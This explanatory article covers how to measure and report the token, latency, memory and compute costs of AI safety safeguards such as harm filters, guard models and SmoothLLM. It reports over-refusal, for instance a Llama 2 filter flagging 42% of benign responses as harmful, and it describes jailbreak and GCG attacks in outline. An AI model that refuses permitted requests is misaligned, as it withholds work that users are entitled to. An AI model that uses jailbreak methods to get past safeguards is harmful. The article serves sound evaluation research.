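# Reporting latency, token cost and resource use in AI safety evaluations

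## What a safety comparison measures and what it often leaves out

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text. Companies that offer one as a chatbot usually add safeguards, such as an instruction to refuse dangerous requests or a second program that screens the responses. Researchers test a safeguard by running the model with and without it and comparing how much harmful text gets through. The safeguard also uses computing power and takes time, but many published comparisons report the harm prevented without giving figures for either.

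Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tested about the simplest safeguard there is: before anyone sees a response, ask a language model whether it is harmful. They took two chat models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and jailbroke them, which means wording a request so that it gets around the model's safety training. From each model they collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses. They then pasted each response into a new prompt, asked whether the text contained harmful content, and sent that prompt to a fresh copy of one of the models, which they call the harm filter. When GPT-3.5 checked its own output, with the question placed after the text, it caught 98% of the harmful responses and raised no false alarms. Phute and colleagues describe this as reducing the attack success rate to "virtually 0". (The starting point was 100% by construction, since the harmful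 half of the test set held only attacks that had already worked.)

They give no matching figure for their own method's running time or token use. They call it "faster and more efficient" than its rivals, arguing that the rivals generate text repeatedly or preprocess the prompt, and they cite a 300% increase in generation time for one of them. But their method makes two model calls for every request, and in the second call the model has to read the whole response again. An operator who wants to block harmful responses, and not merely log them, also has to hold back the first word until the check has finished. Three years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, ran the same check on a small open model, Qwen2-7B, and the model's input rose from about 51 tokens per request to about 449.

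### Tokens, and why writing is slower than reading

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one. Prompt tokens are the model's input, and generated tokens are its output. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the hardware can process its tokens in parallel. Each generated token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time.

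Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large Stanford benchmark usually called HELM, put this into a formula. The total time for a request is a function of the number of prompt tokens, plus a fixed time per generated token. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) has a slightly finer version:

$$T = F(p) + (o - 1)\,g$$

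Here $p$ is the number of prompt tokens, $F(p)$ is the time to process them, $o$ is the number of generated tokens, and $g$ is the time to generate each token after the first. The formula subtracts one from $o$ because processing the prompt also produces the first token of the response. *Breaking the ICE* (2025), a paper on estimating models' energy use and carbon emissions, adopts the same split and describes $F$ as piecewise linear.

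For the harm filter, $p$ is large because it includes the entire response, and $o$ is tiny because the verdict is a few words, so most of the added time is spent reading. By contrast, a safeguard that has the model write its response ten times and then picks one multiplies the generated tokens by ten. Whether it also multiplies the wait depends on whether the operator runs the ten copies at once or one after another, so token counts and delay need separate measurements.

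Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which they use to work on a problem before starting the answer. Providers often hide these tokens from the user but still bill for them. They take time to generate, like any other tokens, so a safeguard that makes a model deliberate longer can add substantial delay and expense without lengthening the visible response.

### What gets compared

A configuration is a model and its settings, prompts, safeguards and tools, tested as one system. The baseline is the same system without the safeguard under test. In the opening example, the baseline is GPT-3.5 alone and the other configuration is GPT-3.5 plus the harm filter. A configuration's overhead is the extra tokens, time or money it uses compared with a named baseline.

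The prompt counts as part of the system because its wording can change the result. Liang and colleagues found that details of a prompt with a few worked examples can move a model's accuracy on a single task from 30% to 80%. If a researcher adds a safeguard and rewrites the prompt in the same step, nobody can tell which of the two changed the result.

The harm filter is an improvised guard model. A guard model is a separate model or classifier that checks prompts or responses and can block them. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built a purpose-made one by training a version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. They used the rest for testing. The model's input has four parts: a written policy (their own has six categories of unsafe content, such as criminal planning and self-harm), an instruction to judge either the user's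 message or the model's response, the conversation, and the required output format. Its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated. An operator can swap in a different policy by changing the input text, but the guard model has to process the policy again at every check.

Two rates describe how well such a system does. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful response. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, define it for $n$ attacks as

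$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{JB}(R_j)$$

where $R_j$ is the response to attack $j$ and JB is a judge that returns 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if not. The judge can be a human, another language model, or a crude search for an opening phrase like "Sure, here's how to", and the choice matters. Robey and colleagues noticed that several commonly used judges count a response as a successful jailbreak when the model has only complained that the question is a string of unrelated words. Attack success rates from papers with different judges are therefore not strictly comparable, before anyone even gets to cost.

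The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Zhang and colleagues count partial refusals as well as full ones. Evaluators need this rate alongside the attack success rate because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Phute and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they used Llama 2 as the filter. When the question of whether the text was harmful came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign responses as harmful, including one to a request for steps to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the text reduced this to 9%. The wording of a safeguard can therefore change the over-refusal rate a great deal while detection of real harm hardly changes (96% against 98%) and the number of tokens stays almost the same.

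### Who is spending the compute

"Cost" in this literature can refer to the spending of three different parties.

The operator, meaning whoever runs the chatbot, spends compute on the safeguard for every request, including harmless ones. This is the expense people have in mind when they talk about an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to have an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

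An attacker needs compute to find a prompt that works. The widely used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues estimate that GCG queries the model about 256,000 times per string by default. Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, runs them all, and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether the attack succeeded. Since $N$ is typically 20 or less, they call the defence "five to six orders of magnitude more efficient" than the attack. That looks too generous on their own numbers. Dividing 256,000 by 20 gives 12,800, about four orders of magnitude, and even with $N = 2$ the ratio is 128,000.

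A bigger problem with the comparison is that the attacker computes each string once, while the operator runs the defense on every request. With $N = 10$, SmoothLLM adds nine queries to each request. If all queries are equal in size, the defense has used more compute than the attack after about 28,500 requests, which is not many for a public chatbot. Robey and colleagues conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, which is true for a single attacked prompt but needn't be for a service that receives few attacks and a lot of ordinary traffic.

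The evaluator decides how much the tested model may use on a task before the test stops, usually by setting a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the system may use. In March 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results suggesting that tests with modest budgets understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. It has since run models with large budgets on tests in other fields, including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and found that a fixed budget can systematically underestimate capability, especially for newer models. AISI also points out that if the budget is too high, the evaluator may pay for tokens that don't improve the estimate. Evaluations can be expensive. HELM used about 12.2 billion tokens over 17.4 million queries, which required $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of processor time for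 the open models.

Extra compute affects results differently depending on whether the attacker, the defender or the evaluator uses it. Robey and colleagues found that attack success tends to rise as the GCG attack runs for more steps and to fall as the SmoothLLM defense uses more copies of the prompt. Raising an evaluator's token budget changes the estimate of what the deployed system can do without changing the system itself. A claim that extra compute makes a model safer or more dangerous is therefore hard to assess without knowing who used it.

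### Green AI and HELM

The complaint that researchers report quality but not resource use predates today's chatbots. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the goal in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The NeurIPS share was 55%, but many of those papers gave mathematical bounds on how fast a method converges.

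Schwartz and colleagues proposed making efficiency an evaluation criterion beside accuracy and having papers state a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model. They estimated the cost of a research result as proportional to $E \cdot D \cdot H$, where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training dataset and $H$ the number of experiments run to tune the model. A safeguard like the harm filter does not change training but raises $E$ for as long as the system is in use. Schwartz and colleagues preferred counting arithmetic operations to measuring elapsed time, which also depends on the hardware and on whatever else the machine is doing.

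Three years later, HELM put a safety measure and a cost measure into one framework. Liang and colleagues evaluated 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as question answering and summarization, with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. They used the same scenarios throughout to expose trade-offs that stay hidden when a metric such as toxicity has its own separate test. They included efficiency because, they argued, users might not want to spend ten times the money or time on a model that is only 0.1% more accurate. Busy servers can distort timings, so they reported a "denoised" run time, which removes the random variation, and, for models whose architecture they knew, an "idealized" run time on uniform hardware.

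This still does not measure the resources a safeguard adds, because Liang and colleagues compared whole models with each other rather than one system with and without a safeguard. Toxicity on the core scenarios was also low on average and similar across models, so there was little difference in safety to compare with run time.

### What defence papers report

A July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes a table showing which side effects earlier work had evaluated. It lists four papers that proposed defences (Llama Guard, SmoothLLM, Self-Defend and ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt) and six benchmarks. According to the table, only the study by Zhang and colleagues evaluated inference cost.

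The authors compiled the tally themselves, and it supports their argument for doing the study. The caption doesn't define how much measurement a paper needs for a filled circle. Some empty circles don't indicate a shortcoming. XSTest, for example, is a set of prompts for catching over-refusal, so it has no safeguard of its own whose overhead could be measured. The rows for defence papers are more informative, and three of them are worth checking against the original papers.

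- **Llama Guard.** The empty circle is fair, at least for the main text. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 sizes partly because it would be cheaper to run, so they had cost in mind. They then report classification quality in detail and no delay or token overhead.
- **Self-Defend.** The table cites Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, who have a second copy of the model check the prompt while the first is already responding. They claim "negligible delay" for ordinary prompts because the checker only has to output the word "No". It's a sensible argument, but they didn't time anything, and their tests were a handful of prompts tried by hand. A fuller paper, *SelfDefend* (2024), followed a few months later and describes the defence as low-cost and lightweight on the basis of an evaluation. The empty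 circle is right about the paper cited and shouldn't be read as a verdict on the method.
- **SmoothLLM.** Here the empty circle is hard to defend. Robey and colleagues name efficiency as one of four things any defence should have, and they give it its own part of the results. They state that the method needs $N$ times as many queries as an undefended model. They also report what a single extra query buys: on the open model Vicuna, GCG's success rate drops from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on how the method alters the characters. An appendix has running times per prompt.

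Zhang and colleagues may have had a narrower test in mind, since they define inference cost as the additional tokens a defence uses. Robey and colleagues count queries and seconds. Either way, the gap is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, and part of it comes from a lack of common units. Someone choosing between these defences would have a query multiple for SmoothLLM, an argument about one short word for Self-Defend, and the size of the model for Llama Guard.

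## Counting tokens and turning them into cost

Tokens are the closest thing to a common unit for comparing the overhead of different safeguards, because any safeguard that calls a language model uses them and the serving software usually reports the count. Converting token counts into an overhead figure still takes several decisions, so two evaluators with the same transcripts can reach quite different numbers.

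### Which calls to count

The token count for a user request includes the tokens from every model call it triggers. The main model's call is the baseline. Checking the prompt with a guard model adds a second call, and checking the response adds a third. If a safeguard rejects a draft and triggers another, the rejected draft's tokens also count because the operator has paid for them.

Researchers often leave out these secondary calls. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the gains from extra computation at the time of answering, for instance from writing several candidate answers and having a model pick one. It lists eleven earlier studies in this area, seven of which used a model as the picker. By its count, only two of those seven included the picker's calls in the budget. In the paper's own mathematics tests, the picker's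 calls made up 12% to 21% of the cost, depending on the model.

Reports should count the evaluator's judge separately. The word "judge" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for a model that chooses which response the user will see and for a model that scores responses for the paper. The first runs in deployment, so its tokens are overhead. The second adds to the cost of the evaluation but not to the cost of the safeguard. Yang and colleagues make this distinction by counting every selection and critique call and leaving grading out of the total.

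A tool call may use no tokens of its own, but the agent (a model that works through a task by using tools) then has to read the output, usually together with the whole conversation so far. Suppose the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with every turn. After ten turns it is 11,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 prompt tokens. A safeguard that adds a few turns can therefore add many more prompt tokens than its own messages contain. Reports have to list the tools' computing time separately. Yang and colleagues did this for one set of 3,959 program runs, which took 838 seconds and used no model tokens.

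Reports also need to state how they count tokens from retries. If a safeguard triggers the retry, the extra tokens count toward the safeguard's usage. If a dropped connection causes it, most evaluators would rather not count the extra tokens against the configuration. Yang and colleagues leave such superseded attempts out of their averages, and note that the averages therefore don't add up to what the project spent. Some providers pass a refused request to a fallback model, which may have different prices. According to *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for UK AISI's evaluation software Inspect, the software prices such a request at the rates of the model that served it, if the provider reports which model that was.

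Missing data can make a configuration look cheaper than it is. The documentation for Pydantic's library for building agents describes a counter for responses that arrive without usage figures. When that counter is above zero, the token and cost totals are only lower bounds. In a similar case, Yang and colleagues audited their own accounts and found 12 task records whose costs the software had set to zero. The missing costs totaled only $6.20, but the error would have lowered the reported cost of three configurations.

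### Prompt, cached, reasoning and answer tokens

A call's total token count is not enough to calculate its cost, because prices differ by token type. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Yang and colleagues used rates of $0.30 per million ordinary prompt tokens, $0.006 per million cached prompt tokens and $1.20 per million generated tokens. At these rates, a generated token costs 200 times as much as a cached one.

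Cached tokens come from prompts that begin with the same text as an earlier prompt. The provider keeps the intermediate results from processing that text and reuses them. A guard model's written policy is a good candidate for caching because, unlike the response being checked, it is the same each time. Some providers charge extra to store the text, so Inspect takes four prices per model, for input, output, cache write and cache read.

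As of February 2026, according to UK AISI, all major providers counted reasoning tokens as output, so these tokens have no separate price. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed output tokens.

Reasoning tokens are still worth recording separately, since the visible text can be a very poor guide to the total. While designing their tests, Yang and colleagues had a model critique an answer at its low reasoning setting. The critique was 255 characters long, but the model had generated 58,173 tokens, of which 58,100 were reasoning. An estimate based on the visible text would have been too low by a factor of about 800. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that a checker that only has to write "No" can still use many tokens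 if it reasons first, although it adds almost none if it answers immediately.

Reporting reasoning and answer tokens separately also helps explain bad results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on openly available models, Verma (2026) limited the small model Qwen3-8B to 256 generated tokens per mathematics problem with its reasoning mode on. The model scored 8.4%, and on average it used all 256 tokens on reasoning and none on the answer. The total alone would have looked like an ordinary response of moderate length.

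In the usage data that OpenAI and Pydantic describe, the input count already includes cached tokens, and the output count already includes reasoning tokens. Adding all four fields together therefore counts the cached and reasoning tokens twice.

### Why tokenizers matter

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary that its developers derived from a large body of text. Different model families have different vocabularies, so the number of tokens in the same text varies between them. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for one model and nine for another.

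One study measured the average number of characters per token for ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The most and least compact tokenizers differed by about 20% to 50% on most kinds of text, including essays and code, and by 100% on numbers and emoji. The study also checked the popular rule that a token is about three quarters of a word. The rule is tolerable for some models on common English words, but words drawn at random from a large English lexical database averaged only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token.

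The gaps are much larger in some other languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) defines a ratio for this, which divides the token count of a text in language $\ell$ by the count of its English version under the same tokenizer $t$:

$$\text{TFR}_{\ell,t} = \frac{\text{tokens}(x_\ell, t)}{\text{tokens}(x_{\text{English}}, t)}$$

*Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the ratio for Tamil is 7.65 with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 1.47 with the Gemma 3 tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) also finds that for Indian languages, the choice of tokenizer alone can change the token cost of the same content by a factor of two to more than ten.

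When an evaluator compares one model with and without a safeguard, the tokenizer stays the same, so the percentage increase in tokens is meaningful for that mix of text. If the safeguard is a guard model from another family, adding its token count to the main model's mixes units. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer would split a Tamil response into several times as many tokens as Gemma 3's. The evaluator can either recount all the text with a single reference tokenizer, which gives a fair measure of length, or convert each model's count into money or compute before adding.

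Even with one tokenizer, the number of queries can understate token use. SmoothLLM alters random characters in each copy of the prompt, which breaks up common words that the tokenizer would otherwise encode as single tokens. The altered copies probably contain more tokens than the original, so a defence that makes ten times as many queries may use somewhat more than ten times the prompt tokens.

### Weighting tokens by price

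With $P_i$ prompt tokens and $G_i$ generated tokens in call $i$, the raw total is a sum over all the calls:

$$K_{\text{raw}} = \sum_i (P_i + G_i)$$

This treats reading a token and writing one as equal. Output-equivalent tokens correct for the difference in price:

$$K_{\text{eq}} = \sum_i (G_i + r P_i), \qquad r = \frac{\text{input price}}{\text{output price}}$$

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, used this unit to study whether planning and checking steps are worth their tokens on financial questions. Their model, GPT-5.4 mini, cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so $r$ is one sixth, or about 0.17. (The budget equation in their paper adds the two kinds of token without the weight, which they introduce only in the text below it. Anyone copying the equation alone would get raw tokens.)

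An invented example at these prices shows how much the two totals can differ. The baseline takes a prompt of 1,000 tokens and generates a response of 500. One safeguard adds a self-check, much like the harm filter in the previous section. The self-check takes 1,700 input tokens (the prompt, the response and 200 tokens of instructions) and generates a verdict of 100 tokens. The alternative safeguard generates five full responses instead of one and picks among them with a rule that uses no tokens.

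| Configuration | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Raw total | Output-equivalent tokens | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 667 | $3,000 |
| With self-check | 2,700 | 600 | 3,300 | 1,050 | $4,725 |
| Five full samples | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 3,333 | $15,000 |

The self-check raises the raw token total by 120% but the price-weighted total by only 57.5%, because nearly all the tokens it adds are cheap prompt tokens. Drawing five samples raises both totals by 400%, because each sample has the same mix of prompt and output tokens as the baseline. The self-check's added cost is therefore about a seventh of that of the five samples, though raw token counts make it look like a little under a third.

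These percentages depend on $r$, which varies from model to model. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, the same self-check would add 50% for Qwen3-Next ($r$ = 0.125) and 78% for GLM-5 ($r$ = 0.3125). If the guard and main models have different prices, a single $r$ is not enough, and it is simplest to price each call separately and add the dollar amounts.

Caching lowers the overhead. If the provider bills cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, and the self-check's prompt opens with the same 1,000 tokens as the user's, the self-check's overhead falls from 57.5% to 35%. It falls only to about 41% if storing those tokens costs a quarter more than the normal input price. The five samples share one prompt, so the same discount, with no storage charge, cuts their overhead from 400% to 310%. Hidden reasoning tokens raise the overhead. If the checker generates 1,000 of them before its verdict,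 the self-check's overhead without caching is 207.5%.

### The budget and the tokens actually used

Evaluators sometimes report a token budget as though it were the cost, which can be wrong in both directions.

Verma raised the cap on Qwen3-8B's responses from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, this time without the reasoning mode. Average use rose only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses had finished long before the lower cap. Accuracy stayed level (93.25% and 93.18%), and only seven final answers changed. Verma didn't measure how long the rare longest responses became, so the average is of little use to an operator who worries about the slowest requests.

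Token caps that are too low change the result. In a related run, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the responses, and accuracy was 51.55%, compared with 0.08% under a cap of eight tokens. A safety test could go wrong in the same way, since a response cut off before its harmful part may count as a failed attack. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the distribution of actual response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the conditions that ended generation.

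Asking a model to stay within a token budget limits its use less reliably than enforcing the budget. With Verma's prompts, Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy hardly changed. An operator who wants to limit a reasoning checker's token use needs a hard cap, and then has to decide what happens when the checker reaches it without a verdict.

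Yang and colleagues make the distinction between allowance and use part of their protocol. They first set an allowance $B$ for a single attempt: 131,072 output tokens for a mathematics or programming task and 393,216 for an agent task. Every other method gets a multiple $m$ of that allowance, and all its calls together must stay within it:

$$\sum_t \tau(c_t) \le m B$$

Here $\tau(c_t)$ is the number of reasoning and answer tokens in call $t$. They then report each method's actual cost alongside its accuracy. On mathematics and programming, methods with a fourfold allowance cost between 1.2 and 5.8 times as much as a single attempt.

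Cost could rise 5.8-fold under a fourfold cap because the cap is four times what one attempt was allowed to use, and most attempts used far less. The 5.8 comes from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on programming, where a single attempt cost $0.013 on average. At $1.20 per million output tokens, that buys at most about 11,000 tokens, or 8% of the allowance. This left room for three attempts and a selection stage that cost almost as much as all three together. The lowest figure, 1.2, comes from a method in which the model critiques its own answer and stops if it approves.

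Low token use doesn't necessarily mean a model is efficient. On tasks in simulated everyday apps, MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.094 per task in a single attempt and $0.002 with the fourfold allowance. With that allowance, it failed to produce a usable plan or selection in 159 of 160 runs, and its success rate fell from 11.9% to zero. Refusals can also lower token use in safety tests, though less severely, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer.

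Giving two systems equal budgets therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Nolasque and colleagues compared two systems under the same cap at each of 14 levels. One answered the question in a single call. The other planned its searches, drafted an answer, checked it with a program and sometimes repaired it. At 1,000 output-equivalent tokens, the simple system got 18% right and the elaborate one 0.1%, because the planning call left no room for an answer. The elaborate system led from 1,500 tokens upwards, and at 42,000 tokens it scored about 44% against 40%. But the simple system still made only one call at the higher caps, while the elaborate one averaged 2.6 calls from 8,000 tokens upwards. The result therefore shows which system does better under a given cap, but not which uses tokens more efficiently. Nolasque and colleagues also logged the money spent but didn't analyze it.

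The same 500,000-token limit can allow very different amounts of work depending on how it counts prompt tokens, especially for agents that reread a long conversation at every turn. Inspect's default limit counts all tokens. The evaluator can instead count only output tokens, or enter a formula such as 10% of input plus all output, which amounts to choosing $r$ = 0.1. This choice can affect any result that depends on the budget, and AISI's large-budget tests suggest that many do.

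### From tokens to compute

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for one token at about twice the number of parameters in the model, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with $M$ parameters,

$$C \approx 2 M K_{\text{raw}}$$

In the invented example, the baseline's 1,500 tokens take about 24 trillion operations on a model with 8 billion parameters. The self-check adds 1,800 tokens and about 29 trillion operations, a 120% increase in both. If a guard model with 1 billion parameters and the same tokenizer does the checking instead, the 1,800 tokens take only 3.6 trillion operations, a 15% increase. For a small guard model, compute is therefore a much better guide than the token count.

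The rule's estimate is too low for very long prompts because it omits the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case $M$ should count only those parameters. Many commercial providers don't publish this number. The rule also assigns the same arithmetic to prompt and generated tokens, even though generation is slower and providers charge more for it.

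Much of that difference comes from moving data in and out of memory, which a count of operations leaves out. Yang and colleagues cite work in which memory access removes much of the apparent advantage of small models when they generate many samples or reason at length, and safeguards commonly use small models for both.

The load on the hardware also has a large effect, because requests served at the same time share the work of moving the model's parameters. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates from published hardware and model specifications that, for one model and graphics card, generating a token takes about 285 times as much work as reading one when the card serves a single request, and about 13 times as much when it serves 70 at once. The price ratio in the example is six. Output-equivalent tokens are therefore a reasonable measure of the customer's bill but only a rough measure of the work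 behind it.

An operator that runs its own hardware can calculate a price directly:

$$\text{cost per million output tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly hardware cost}}{3600 \times \text{output tokens per second}} \times 10^6$$

Verma calculated the cost per output token on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card, at an assumed $4 an hour. A million output tokens cost $7.96 when the card handled one request at a time and $0.063 when it handled many together, about a 127-fold difference. Even a small guard model could therefore be expensive per token if it runs on its own lightly used card.

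### What stays fixed when prices change

Token prices can change which of two configurations costs less. Yang and colleagues priced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its peak rate, although the off-peak rate is about half and most of their calls ran off-peak. Flash, writing three answers and judging them, solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at a peak-rate cost of $0.176 each. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 at $0.103. At half price, the same Flash tokens cost $0.088, and a buyer has to decide whether Opus's five additional correct answers are worth the extra money.

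For this reason, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* presents the token ratio as its main result and its dollar figures as illustrations based on May 2026 prices. A safeguard study can also publish the number of prompt, cached, reasoning and answer tokens for each call, along with the model's name, the prices and their date. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at new prices without rerunning the models.

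Anyone with the saved text and the same version of the tokenizer will get the same token count, but running the test again may give a different count because the model may write something different. Verma found that, even with random sampling turned off, replacing the part of the serving software that computes how tokens relate to each other changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to check because the provider doesn't release the text, so an outside evaluator must rely on the provider's count.

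## Measuring delay, memory and energy

A token count does not include the time a request spends in a queue or the work of programs other than the language model. Evaluators therefore have to time the system directly. They also have to measure memory and energy use if they want to know how much load a safeguard puts on the operator's hardware.

### The parts of latency

Latency is the wall-clock time from sending a request to receiving the response, or a stated part of it. For models on a provider's servers, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, add a third term, $Q$, to the runtime formula from the first section:

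$$T = Q + F(p) + (o - 1)\,g$$

$Q$ covers network travel time, any wait in the provider's queue, and slowdowns from other customers' requests. The other terms are the same as before, and the time to first token is $Q + F(p)$. With a reasoning model, the user sees nothing until the hidden reasoning is finished, so a report should state whether it measures the time to the first token of any kind or to the first visible token.

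Generation usually takes up most of the total response time. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that a model the size of OpenAI's davinci (175 billion parameters), running on eight A100 graphics cards, would take 0.178 seconds to process a 512-token prompt and 0.081 seconds to generate each token. A 100-token response to that prompt would take 8.2 seconds in total, 98% of it spent on generation.

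### Four places to put a check

The delay a check adds depends on when it runs. Suppose a request spends 0.1 seconds on the network and in the queue. The model processes the prompt in 0.3 seconds and writes a 201-token response, taking 20 milliseconds for each token after the first. The first token appears at 0.4 seconds and the last at 4.4 seconds. Now suppose the operator adds a guard model that takes 0.2 seconds per check.

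| Where the check runs | First text appears | Response complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Before the model | 0.6 s | 4.6 s |
| Beside the model | 0.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Beside the model, with a slow check of 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 4.4 s |
| During streaming, holding text until it passes | 1.58 s | 4.6 s |
| After the model | 4.6 s | 4.6 s |

When the guard runs before the main model, the main model waits for the guard's verdict, so the whole response arrives 0.2 seconds later. If the guard blocks the prompt, the user gets a refusal after 0.2 seconds and the main model doesn't run.

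A guard can run beside the main model, with both starting on the prompt at the same time, as in SelfDefend. A quick verdict arrives before the first token and adds no delay. If the guard needs 1.5 seconds, perhaps because it reasons first, the operator holds back the main model's text until the verdict arrives, then releases what has been written all at once, and the response still finishes on time. This only works if the two models don't compete for the same hardware. When the guard blocks a prompt, the main model's work up to that point is wasted.

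Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying text as the model writes it. If the guard checks roughly every 50 tokens and the operator holds each piece until it passes, the first piece is ready at 1.38 seconds and appears at 1.58 seconds. The model keeps writing during the checks, so only the last check adds to the total time. The operator could instead display text immediately and delete it if it fails. The first token would then appear at 0.4 seconds as usual, but the user could have read 60 tokens of harmful text before the first check finishes.

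**After the model.** The user sees nothing for 4.6 seconds.

Checking before, during or after generation gives the same total of 4.6 seconds, but the user looks at a blank screen for 0.6 seconds in one case and 4.6 in another. An evaluator who times only complete responses would miss this difference, which matters to a person reading along but not to an agent that needs the whole response before its next step.

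### Extra delay and extra memory

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of safeguards against jailbreaks, define the two measurements most relevant to an operator:

$$\text{Extra delay} = \bar{T}_{\text{with}} - \bar{T}_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{Memory overhead} = M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}$$

$\bar{T}$ is the average time for a complete response, and $M$ is the peak memory use on the graphics cards (GPUs), each measured with and without the safeguard.

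Wang and colleagues found that extra delay can be negative for some checks that run before the model, because blocking a prompt saves the time of answering it. In the invented example, a blocked prompt takes 0.2 seconds instead of 4.4. If the guard blocks 10% of requests, the average extra delay is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 4.2 = -0.24$ seconds, even though everyone who gets an answer waits longer. The average falls below zero once the guard blocks about 4.5% of requests, whether or not those requests are harmful, so a guard with a high over-refusal rate can appear fast. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by timing harmless prompts and attacks separately.

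They also found that the same guard model adds more delay when it runs after the main model than before it, which they attribute to waiting for the response. That explanation is right for attacks that an early check would have stopped. For a harmless request, both totals include the whole response, so any remaining difference more likely comes from the guard having to process more text.

Peak memory can reflect a software setting instead of what a model needs. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports peak memory for guard models trained to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, used 78.25 GB on an 80 GB card, against 78.03 GB for a similar guard without reasoning. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, used 77.66 GB. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up about 16 GB in the large model and 2 GB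 in the small one. The totals are nearly the same because Liu and colleagues set the serving software, vLLM, to use 95% of the card's memory. They therefore don't show an operator whether a guard would fit beside the main model.

Low memory overhead doesn't imply low use of other resources. Wang and colleagues measured no extra memory for SmoothLLM, which needs no second model, but each of its altered prompts takes computing time.

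Memory affects cost most when a system no longer fits on one card. Narayanan and colleagues found that older V100 cards were slower than A100s and also more expensive overall, although they had expected the V100s to be cheaper. This was partly because a V100 had 32 GB of memory and an A100 had 80 GB, so many models needed twice as many V100s. Similarly, a guard that fits into spare memory may need no new hardware, while a slightly larger one needs another card.

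### What a mean hides

If one guard takes 0.3 seconds on every request, and another takes 0.1 seconds on 98 requests out of 100 and 10 seconds on the remaining two, perhaps because it occasionally reasons at length, both have a mean of about 0.3 seconds. But the second is faster for almost everybody and intolerably slow for a few.

The median delay, which half of all requests stay under, is 0.3 seconds for the first guard and 0.1 seconds for the second. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest requests. Only the slowest 5% of requests exceed the 95th percentile, and only the slowest 1% exceed the 99th. The second guard's 95th percentile is still 0.1 seconds, and its slow requests show up only in the 99th, so it helps to publish more than one percentile.

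Slow requests matter more when a task requires many requests. If an agent makes 20 checked calls and their delays are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is among the slowest 1% of calls, and a 64% chance that at least one is among the slowest 5%.

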